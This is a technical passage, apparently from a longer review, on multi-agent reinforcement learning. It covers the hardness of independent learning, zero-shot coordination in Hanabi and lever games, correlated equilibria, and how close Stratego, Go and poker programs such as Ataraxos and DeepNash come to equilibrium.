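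Jordan and Kamgarpour's simulations show how hard the condition is to meet. In a transmission game, two users each have a queue that is empty or holds a packet, and a sensor that reads it correctly only 55% of the time. Even with so much noise, ρ is about 0.004. For windows shorter than the whole six-stage game, the formula gives an ε of more than 280, although no player can earn more than 6. Under the theorem, players would then have to remember the entire game and, for ε = 0.1, play more than 10²⁸ games per update.

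In practice, 100,000 games per update were enough. The researchers ran the algorithm eight times for each window length and computed exactly how much a player with full memory could gain by deviating. This gain fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within about 20 updates and then levelled off. Lengthening the window lowered the final gain up to five observations, but extra memory beyond that made no difference.

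The other test was a navigation task in which two agents cross a small grid through a narrow passage. Filter stability fails here because an agent that is certain it has reached the goal stays certain. Agents that remembered only the latest observation earned a combined reward of about −19, compared with 5.15 for agents with a window of two and 5.32 for those with a window of three. The game has too many histories to check how close these policies are to equilibrium. Neither test includes a centrally trained method, so the results don't show what the players lose by learning separately.

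### When a central algorithm fails too

Outside such special classes, independent learning runs into a barrier even when every player can see the state. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether players in a general-sum game with many stages can all keep their regret low by running the same efficient algorithm independently. They proved three negative results:

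- With two players whose policies react only to the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = PPAD.
- With three players who may use their whole history, none can unless PPAD problems have fast randomised algorithms.
- If the rules are unknown, the algorithm needs a number of queries to a simulator that is exponential in the number of players, however much computing time it has.

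All three results also cover central algorithms that control every player, and the first two hold even if the algorithm knows all the rules. The problem is hard because the algorithm has to produce a reasonably short list of joint policies on which every player has low regret, with the players randomising independently in each policy.

The proof for two players takes a one-move game whose equilibrium is hard to find and repeats it many times, with each player seeing all the earlier moves. Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 joint policies with low regret, and one is chosen at random for the next game. A player who knows the list can watch its opponent's first few moves, predict the later ones almost as well as if it knew which policy was in use, and play best responses for the rest of the game. Because regret is low, the player gains almost nothing by doing this. So at least one of the 1,000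 policies must, at some stage, be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-move game. Searching the list would find this approximate equilibrium, so the algorithm would have solved a PPAD-hard problem.

If policies can use the whole history, the opponent might notice this behaviour and punish it. The three-player proof prevents this by adding a "kibitzer", who advises one of the other players on a move. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would gain by taking the advice, and the player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always find advice that loses it nothing on average, so the others can't punish it. It is not yet known whether the result holds for two players with full memory.

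Regret in these results is relative to policies that may remember the past. Erez and colleagues had shown in 2022 that independent learners can keep regret low relative to policies that react only to the current state, but such policies can be a weak standard. In a two-stage example from Foster and colleagues, the opponent picks one of two actions at random and then repeats it. The player earns ½ if the opponent's first action is action 1, and another ½ for matching the opponent at the second stage. Any policy without memory earns ½ on average, while one that remembers its first reward can earn ¾.

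Hidden information can't remove this barrier, since games with a visible state are a special case of games with hidden information. Bai and colleagues prove that independent learners can have low regret in general-sum game trees with several players. The results are compatible because the resources these learners need grow with the number of information sets, and a repeated game has exponentially many of them.

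Centralising the training therefore doesn't solve this problem, but sharing randomness during play does. In V-learning, which several groups developed in 2021 and 2022, the players first learn independently and then use a shared source of random numbers to coordinate which policies they follow. This finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. The equilibrium may mix exponentially many joint policies, which is too many for the argument about watching the first few moves to work.

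A central trainer could provide the shared randomness by giving every player the same list of random numbers in advance. The players would then have to use the list whenever they play, and the result would be a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may not be a Nash equilibrium.

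## What can self-play not settle outside two-player zero-sum games?

Suppose two laboratories train separately on the same two-player zero-sum game and reach different equilibria. Pairing the first player's policy from one laboratory with the second player's policy from the other still gives an equilibrium, because each policy guarantees its own side at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

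Equilibria of other games often lack this property. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that meet head-on and must swerve. In some training runs both learn to swerve left, and in others both learn to swerve right. Each pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. Choosing which equilibrium to play is called equilibrium selection, and centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) solves this problem only for players who train together.

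### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a one-move game. Two partners each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they receive nothing.

Both partners pulling the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever lever it is. Self-play maximises reward, so it settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and chance decides which. Partners from the same run therefore earn 1, but partners from separate runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, and two strangers could work this out from the rules because it is the only lever that differs from the rest. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because partners who can practise together earn less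 by agreeing on the odd lever than on any other.

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the training rewards. Before each training game, it shuffles the names of the nine equal levers separately for each player. A player who always pulls "lever 3" then matches a partner with the same habit only one time in nine. The odd lever keeps its place, so it earns 0.9 every time. In general, let Φ be the set of symmetries, meaning the ways to rename states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Ordinary self-play maximises the expected reward J(π₁, π₂), and other-play maximises

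the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

The trainer has to know the symmetries in advance. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, no method could get strangers an average reward above 0.1, because the rules would not distinguish one lever from another.

### Strangers playing Hanabi

In Hanabi, players learn about their own hidden cards from their partners' hints about colour and rank, and the maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. Hu and colleagues trained 12 pairs with each of several methods, varying the random seed and network design, and then swapped partners between pairs, a test called cross-play. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for the game. Some versions also had to predict whether each card was playable.

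| Method | Partners from the same run | Partners from different runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The same-run scores do not predict the collapse. In one pairing, a player hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Such a misunderstanding can lead to a wrong play, and three wrong plays end the game.

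Other-play also seemed to help with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play program, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play program, averaging 9.15.

Two real laboratories would differ in more than their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 implementations of other-play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that learned to play reasonably well. Partners from different implementations scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for partners from different runs of the same implementation. This supports the usual test, which pairs runs of the same implementation, but only for one method in one game.

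### Why removing symmetries is not enough

Other-play can also leave ties between incompatible plans. Treutlein and colleagues use a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the partners gain 1 for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different ones. They can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, so other-play rates them equally. But if one partner repeats and the other switches, they earn −0.5 on average.

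Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain part of the gap that remained in Hanabi. They break the ties with a scoring rule that both laboratories adopt beforehand, and prove that this is optimal when players can agree on an algorithm but not on names for the actions. They also regard it as unsatisfactory, because strangers have not agreed on an arbitrary rule in advance.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a remedy that needs no list of symmetries: a much larger entropy bonus, the same change that makes policies less exploitable in zero-sum games. They illustrate it with this common-reward game:

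| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the bonus, self-play settles on A or B, and partners taken from separate runs average 0. The bonus keeps both players close to random during training. With a random partner, A and B each earn ⅓ on average and C earns 1, so every run comes to prefer C. After training, each player always takes its most probable action, which is C.

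Forkel and colleagues prove that above some level of the bonus, exact policy gradients in continuous time lead to the same joint policy from every starting point. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the bonus's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and hardly changed the same-run score (24.51 to 24.48). With five players, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.08 raised the cross-play score from 0.32 to 21.27.

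A large bonus doesn't solve the lever game. With a nearly random partner, each of the nine equal levers earns about 0.1 and the odd one about 0.09, so the odd lever becomes the least likely choice. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method that makes players interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. Off-belief learning had been among the best methods for Hanabi, but *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports that it also fails completely in the lever game. *Expected Return Symmetries* instead returns to other-play, using symmetries learned from play so that nobody has to supply them.

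Forkel and colleagues give another example in which randomness leads to a worse result. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can show it to Bob, which reduces the reward by 8. Bob adds 10 to the reward by naming the pet correctly and subtracts 10 by naming it wrongly. Either player can instead end the game for a reward of 1. Showing the pet yields 10 − 8 = 2 if Bob answers correctly. But a randomness bonus large enough to rule out secret codes also makes Bob answer wrongly too often, so Alice learns to end the game for 1.

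### Agreeing with yourself and agreeing with others

By 2026, separate runs of one method could cooperate almost perfectly in Hanabi. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether that carries over to play with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular with human players.

In another method, a language model had two hours to write a Hanabi program and improve it by self-play, without seeing the programs from other runs. In some runs it also received a written description of the human conventions. A hybrid method trained a neural network by high-entropy self-play, with an extra reward for matching such a program's moves.

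| Method | Same run | Different runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, using GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

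Agents trained with high-entropy self-play lost almost no points when paired with agents from other runs, but lost about 20 when paired with the convention bot. The runs had all settled on one way of playing, and the bot's human designers had settled on another. The rules of Hanabi allow both, so more self-play can't reveal which conventions an unfamiliar partner uses. The hybrid did better because someone had given it that information.

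The language models also had an advantage on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, where nobody gave them any conventions. Partners from separate self-play runs averaged between −81 and 40 on its six kitchen layouts, while partners using separate programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218. Chirra and colleagues doubt that the models had memorised solutions, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the layouts and its programs still beat the earlier methods. But models trained on much the same text may share a sense of what is natural, as people do, which would help them choose the same equilibrium.

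### Settling for too little

Partners who train together avoid these misunderstandings, but they can still settle for a low reward, as the players in the Climb Game did. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Stag is better only if the partner chooses it more than 75% of the time, so learners who start with an even mix move towards hare and get 3 each instead of 4. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learning generally tends to select the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the partner will do, rather than the one with the higher reward.

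A central trainer can sometimes do better by training the players in order. Mandersloot (2020) did this for the two-player tiger problem in *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic*. Each learner received the probability of every combination of the players' histories and the current decision rules of the players before it. Because the later player could adapt to a proposed change before the trainer judged it, the team consistently escaped poor equilibria and found the best policy. All this information comes from the policies, not from anyone's observations, so using it in training doesn't require the players to communicate later.

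When interests differ, a player may also have to consider how the others learn. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, 2018) describes learners that usually end up defecting against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) makes each player account for how its policy affects the other's next update. Players trained this way discovered tit-for-tat, which cooperates as long as the other player does, and earned more than the earlier learners.

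### Two teammates and an opponent

Teammates who face an opponent may also need to coordinate their choices while keeping them unpredictable to the opponent. Suppose two teammates each choose 0 or 1 while an opponent guesses their choice. The team wins if both teammates choose the same number and the opponent guesses wrong.

If the teammates choose 1 independently with probabilities p and q, the opponent can reduce the team's chance of winning to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Their product is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one can't exceed ¼. The team reaches ¼ when each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, but their bits then disagree half the time. If both teammates can see a coin toss that the opponent can't, they can always agree and win half their games. The opponent can hold them to that rate by guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

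Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997 to describe the first case. The teammates use the independent policies that maximise the team's worst-case payoff, and the opponent's policy completes a Nash equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium is better for the team, but some can be worse. In this game, the players are also in equilibrium if both teammates always choose 1 and the opponent always guesses 1. The team then never wins, and neither teammate can change that alone. Self-play could therefore reach an equilibrium and still leave the team with no wins.

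In the version with correlation, the team uses a secret shared signal to choose a plan for all its members before the game, which raises its result from ¼ to ½.

The two values differ because a team treated as one player lacks perfect recall. The second teammate doesn't know what the first chose. The combined player faces the same game as the forgetful hider with two slips of paper, with the payoffs rescaled. That game had no equilibrium because the hider could change both slips at once, but the game between two separate teammates and their opponent has an equilibrium because each teammate can change only its own bit.

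Kuhn's theorem doesn't apply to the combined player, so independent randomisation can't reproduce a random choice of joint plan. Better training alone can't solve this problem for CTDE. Centralised training may find a plan in which the teammates always agree on a random bit, but two networks that draw their own random numbers can't carry it out. They would need a shared list of random numbers, kept secret from the opponent, who could otherwise win every game.

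### What low regret gives in general-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret leads the players' average policies to a Nash equilibrium. In other games it leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Suppose that after T rounds no player has an average regret above ε. Before each new game, a device picks one of those rounds at random and assigns every player its policy from that round. A player who ignores the device and uses one fixed policy gains at most ε on average, because this gain cannot exceed the player's average regret. The device's distribution over joint policies is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

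The device is essential. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken take turns to stay on course while the other swerves. Each earns 7 and 2 alternately, or 4.5 on average. Either driver would have earned 3.5 by always staying on course and 4 by always swerving, so neither has any regret. If each driver instead independently uses its own average policy, staying half the time and swerving half the time, they crash a quarter of the time. Each then earns 3.75 on average but could earn 4 by always swerving, so the average policies aren't an equilibrium.

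Coarse correlated equilibria can also recommend actions that make no sense. In this game both players receive the reward shown:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 10 |
| Player 1 chooses C | −1 | 9 |

C is always worse than B by 1. Suppose a device recommends A to both players half the time, and the other half it recommends C to player 1 and B to player 2. If both obey, each earns 9.5 on average. Player 1 would earn at most 5 by ignoring the device and making a fixed choice, and player 2 would earn at most 4.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is an equilibrium only because players must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. A player who had already seen a recommendation to choose C would switch to B.

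A correlated equilibrium rules this out, but ordinary low regret doesn't guarantee one. The players would also need low regret compared with rules such as "choose B whenever you would have chosen C". Garrido-Merchán notes that self-play is nevertheless often credited with guaranteeing a correlated equilibrium.

Even a correlated equilibrium depends on who sees the signal. In the Chicken example where both drivers got 5, each driver saw only its own recommended action. If both could see the full recommendation, a driver who saw that both should swerve would stay on course and earn 7 instead of 6. A public signal, such as a traffic light, can only choose among Nash equilibria in a one-move game. In Chicken, the highest equal payoff it can give the drivers is about 4.67, which they can already get by randomising independently. A shared list of random numbers is a public signal if each player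 can use it to work out what the others will do. Private signals need a trusted party that stays available during play.

### Larger populations and equilibrium solvers

Marris and colleagues extended policy-space response oracles (PSRO) to general-sum games in 2021. Their method, joint PSRO, finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the table of payoffs between stored policies. Linear programming can compute such an equilibrium for any number of players. Each player's next policy is a best response to the equilibrium's mixture of the other players' policies.

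With exact best responses, this converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game. The players still need a device to choose a combination of policies before each game. The table also grows quickly with the number of players. At twenty policies per player, it has 8,000 combinations for three players and 3.2 million for five.

Training every best response from scratch also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, store all the policies in one network and use a short list of numbers to select which one it plays. Skills such as moving around can then carry over from one policy to the next, but training a new policy can also change the old ones. A best response is trained only in the situations it meets, and its behaviour elsewhere can drift until a later opponent leads it there. Liu and colleagues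 therefore freeze a copy of the network at each round and train the new version to reproduce the old policies. If the copying is exact, the convergence proof for joint PSRO still applies. In several small games, the method approached equilibrium about as fast as joint PSRO with exact best responses. They also used it for simulated robot control and a capture-the-flag game, which are too large for exact solvers.

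Another approach, Nash Q-learning, aims for a Nash equilibrium at every step. Hu and Wellman developed it for games with a visible state. It treats the estimated action values in each state as a payoff table and solves the table for an equilibrium. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the convergence proof requires either that every table that comes up has an outcome that is best for all players at once, or that every table has a saddle point. The players must also consistently use that kind of equilibrium. If a table has several equilibria, players who choose different ones may never converge.

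*DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to hidden information. Its Deep Nash Q-Network trains players for a five-turn bidding game in which each has a private budget. In each turn, the highest bidder wins 1 point and pays its bid from its budget. A centralised critic takes all the budgets as input and predicts the payoffs for the possible bids, and a solver uses these predictions to find equilibria. Each player's policy learns to copy its part of the equilibrium using only its own budget and the previous bids.

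With three or more players, the exact version looks only for deterministic equilibria. If it finds several, it averages each player's actions over all of them, which brings back the selection problem. In Chicken, for example, this rule would make each driver swerve half the time, which is not an equilibrium. If it finds none, as would happen in a game like matching pennies, there is no target for training the policy. The approximate version solves a separate zero-sum game for each pair of players and averages the results. With four players and bids up to 15, this reduces the number of payoffs from 262,144 to 1,536. It trained for 200 rounds in about 40 minutes, while the exact version took about 20 hours to train for 87 rounds.

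Xie and colleagues judge the policies by how much of their budgets they spend and how decisively they bid, and the version that needs less computation did as well or better on these measures. Neither measure shows how close the players are to equilibrium, and the paper doesn't report exploitability. In both versions the critic learns only who wins the current turn, and a player trying only to win that turn should bid its whole budget, so short-sighted players would also spend heavily. The solver also uses budgets that the players can't see, so copying it carries the same risk as copying an expert who can see the tiger.

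## How close are the strongest game-playing agents to equilibrium?

Nobody knows how close the strongest programs are to equilibrium in the largest games. These programs beat top human players, but researchers can compute exact exploitability only in games small enough to traverse. In larger games, they have to judge a program by its results against the opponents that have tried to beat it.

### Estimating exploitability from below

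To compute a program's exploitability exactly, we fix its policy and find a challenger's best response in each role. This is easier than finding an equilibrium because the fixed policy determines what the challenger should believe about the hidden information. At each of the challenger's information sets, the computer weights the nodes by the probability that chance and the program's actions lead there. It then works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best action at each information set.

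It is hard to measure how close an agent is to equilibrium because the computer has to visit the whole game tree. The tree for Stratego has about 10¹⁷⁵ times as many nodes as the tree for Go, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Even writing down the agent's policy can take too long. Abrupt Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board has 27.33 million information sets, so a program that searches for one second per move would need 316 days to give its action probabilities at all of them.

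The usual substitute is approximate exploitability. Researchers freeze the program and train an opponent against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained opponent can't do better than a best response, so in a two-player zero-sum game

½[u₁(x̂, y) + u₂(x, ŷ)] ≤ Expl(x, y),

where x and y are the program's policies for the two roles, x̂ and ŷ are the trained opponents, and u₁ and u₂ are the players' expected rewards. This is only a lower bound. Suppose the hider in hidden matching pennies plays heads 60% of the time. A best response earns 0.2, but a poorly trained guesser who calls heads 70% of the time earns only 0.08.

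Training can fail to find the best strategy even against a simple opponent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) studies a four-player card game in which players race to empty their hands. One program trained only against a fixed set of hand-written rules and won 37.8% of its test games against three players using those rules. Another program trained against its own current policy and won 43.5%, though it never played against the rules in training. The first program's win rate therefore understates how often the rules can be beaten.

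A third program, which trained against past versions of itself, won 40.6%. Patwa ran each method once and tested it on 1,000 games, so the gap between training against current and past versions could easily be chance. The program that trained against its current policy also learned from all four seats in each game, while the one that trained against the rules learned from only one.

A match between two programs also gives a lower bound on exploitability. If A wins an average of m from B and they play each role equally often, then B's exploitability is at least m. The match gives no upper limit on A's exploitability, however large m is.

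### Strong programs with large weaknesses

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017). Their challenger used a program's own policy to work out how likely it was to hold each hand, then chose the action that would win the most if both players only checked and called for the rest of the hand. This crude method won more than three big blinds per hand from strong programs, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It lost to DeepStack, a poker program that searches during play, but a better challenger might not have lost.

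Strong programs can have large weaknesses even in games without hidden information. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent could consult KataGo's network during training, and it eventually won more than 97% of its games. It won by luring KataGo into misjudging groups of stones that form a ring, though it didn't play Go well in general. A human expert learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo's self-play games had not exposed the problem.

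### DeepNash

In Stratego, players try to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece reveals its type only when it fights. DeepNash, which DeepMind trained with regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon. DeepNash did not search during play, because DeepMind judged that game-tree search would not scale to Stratego.

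DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted on Gravon in April 2022, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* why this test was weaker than it looks. Most players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for flaws they could exploit repeatedly. Against visitors at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

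### Training Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a stronger Stratego program than DeepNash, for much less money. The table compares the two. DeepNash's cost is a rough estimate because the length of its training comes from one developer's recollection.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
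| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 chips for a week, plus four for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |

One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learn by policy gradient through self-play, with a penalty that keeps their play partly random. The move network uses the penalty from magnetic mirror descent, with a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece.

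The penalty and the step size both shrink during training. After t iterations, the move network uses

penalty strength = 0.05/t^0.3,

learning rate = 0.5/t^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001.

Over about 42,000 iterations, the penalty strength falls from 0.05 to 0.002 and the learning rate falls by a factor of 20. The two have to fall together because, as in matching pennies, a weak penalty stops the cycling only if the steps are small. Starting with a strong penalty and large steps lets the program improve quickly, and ending with a weak penalty reduces the bias towards random play.

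The schedule matters in practice. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly, the program stayed weak. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play became nearly deterministic and often easy to exploit, and further improvement was slow. No theorem guarantees that this schedule leads a neural network to equilibrium.

Other choices reduced the computation needed for training. The move network is trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantage, which made each iteration about 2.5 times faster. This also improved the final policy, though Sokota and colleagues don't know why. The critic shares the move network and receives only the information available to the acting player, so it is local rather than centralised.

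Sokota and colleagues also played 22 saved versions of the program against each other, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat all the earlier ones. This suggests that training was not going round in a cycle, in which each version might beat only its predecessor, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Searching with a belief network

Sokota and colleagues used privileged information to train a separate belief network for Ataraxos on games that the finished program played against itself. In every position, the network received what one player knew and learned to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces, which the simulator records. During real games, it needs only the player's own information.

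Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. It samples about 1,000/n possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network, where n is the number of legal moves.
2. It tries every legal move in each arrangement and plays on for another 39 moves, using the move network for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q(m) for each move m, between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win.
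4. It draws its move from a new policy, with probabilities proportional to

[exp(q(m)) × ρ(m)^0.002 × π(m)^0.02]^(1/0.022),

where ρ is the random reference policy and π is the move network's policy.

The search applies a single learning update to one decision. If ρ and π treat two moves equally and one is worth 0.01 more, the search chooses the better move 61% of the time, rising to 99% if the difference is 0.1. A search takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100 chip.

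The table gives Elo ratings for several versions. A lead of 123 Elo points corresponds to a score of about 67%, though Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2148 |
| No pull towards the random reference policy | 2174 |
| No pull towards the move network's policy | 1733 |

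The belief network seems to help, although the 95% intervals for the ratings with and without it overlap slightly. Searching without the pull towards the trained policy (last row) makes the program much weaker than not searching at all. The search then picks whatever works best against the move network, and those moves exploit quirks that other opponents don't share.

### What the match against Niemeijer tests

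Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer at Stratego 20 times over three weeks, winning 15 games, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and has held first place in the rankings for more than 600 weeks. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

The match design favoured the human. Ataraxos played a fixed policy, and Niemeijer knew it wouldn't adapt. He had time to prepare between games, and received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. He could have repeatedly exploited any weakness he found. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, which archives the games, notes that a three-time world champion considered this a large handicap for the program.

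If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one match in 3,900. Niemeijer was adapting, so the games weren't independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship, who played a wider range of styles.

None of this sets an upper bound on exploitability. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. His results therefore imply only that the exploitability of Ataraxos is at least −0.7, and we already knew it was at least 0. An upper bound would have to hold against every possible opponent, including ones that play unlike any human.

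The match was therefore a much better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but a weaker one than the attack on KataGo. Niemeijer had 20 games and couldn't inspect the network, while the Go attacker trained against a frozen copy of its target. Sokota and colleagues report no attack of that kind on Ataraxos. They have published their code, which should make such an attack easier to attempt.

### Barrage Stratego

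Sokota and colleagues used the same methods for Barrage Stratego, which gives each player eight pieces and involves more bluffing and luck. They first tested the program without search because the belief network was still training.

| Opponent | Program | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | No search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | No search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
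| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | No search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The third result alone is weak evidence, since a program only as strong as its opponent would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games more than a quarter of the time. The search version did better even though Niemeijer had already spent 50 games learning how the program arranges its pieces. Together, the four series are strong evidence that the program beats top players overall, but its opponents won 64 games between them, so it still loses a fair number of games.

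### New records in Hanabi and Dou Dizhu

Ataraxos also set records in cooperative Hanabi and in Dou Dizhu, but a newer program soon broke those records. In *Field-Time Transformers*, Fan and Farina (2026) changed the policy network and trained it with VRPO and its centralised critic. Their network keeps a separate history for each important part of the game, such as each colour and rank in Hanabi. It alternates between comparing the parts at one moment and processing each part's history.

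The table gives average Hanabi scores out of 25. For the middle column, all the players searched.

| Players | Ataraxos, no search | Ataraxos, search | Field-Time Transformer, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 24.78 |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 24.96 |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 24.95 |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 24.86 |

A substantial part of this comes from the network design. In two-player Hanabi, Fan and Farina also trained a standard recurrent network with the same critic and about the same computation per move. It reached the maximum score in 73.2% of games, compared with 84.7% for the new design.

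A Hanabi score measures how well a team does, not how close it is to equilibrium. But if new policies score higher, that proves the earlier ones weren't the best possible.

In Dou Dizhu, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou by 0.199 points per game with search and by 0.152 without it. The Field-Time Transformer then beat Ataraxos with search by 0.194 points, with a standard error of 0.015. If we treat the two peasants as one player, the exploitability of Ataraxos in this game is therefore at least about 0.19. Part of that gain may require both peasants to change their policies together, whereas a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing policy alone.

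Fan and Farina also tested their design on fog-of-war chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) had introduced Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. Because Obscuro's code isn't public, Fan and Farina rebuilt its search and gave it about as many positions to examine as the original. Without searching, their own program scored 59.6% against this rebuilt version. The original Obscuro might do better than the rebuilt one, and the score doesn't measure how exploitable Fan and Farina's program is.

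### Making larger games measurable

Libraries of test games have the same problem. BluffJAX, by Reddi and colleagues, includes ten games but computes exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker. For the other eight it counts chips or wins, and its baseline tests use fixed, pretrained opponents. In two-player Texas hold'em, for example, the opponent is a version of ReBeL trained for 5 million steps. Two learners based on neural fictitious self-play typically failed to break even against it after 10 million steps.

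*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make a game much longer while keeping exploitability computable. In its version of Kuhn poker, to bet, a player has to walk across a grid to the "bet" square before time runs out. A player who reaches no action square forfeits. The players can't see or affect each other while they walk, so it is possible to compute how likely each player is to end on each square, and then calculate exploitability in the original small game.

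Ordinary self-play often failed in these games because the players rarely reached the right squares by chance. In a four-card version of Goofspiel with 20 steps per decision, its exploitability stayed at about 6, which Lanier and colleagues describe as no meaningful learning. Starting training games from positions in recorded play reduced exploitability substantially. The recorded players walked competently but chose their bids at random, so the method needs recordings that include useful positions but doesn't need them to show good strategy.

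Changing where games start can also change the equilibrium. Suppose training for hidden matching pennies always starts after the hider has laid down a coin, and 60% of the recorded coins show heads. The guesser learns to call heads every time, because no hider in training can respond by switching to tails. In the real game, a hider could win every time by playing tails. Lanier and colleagues built a game with this problem, and training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7.

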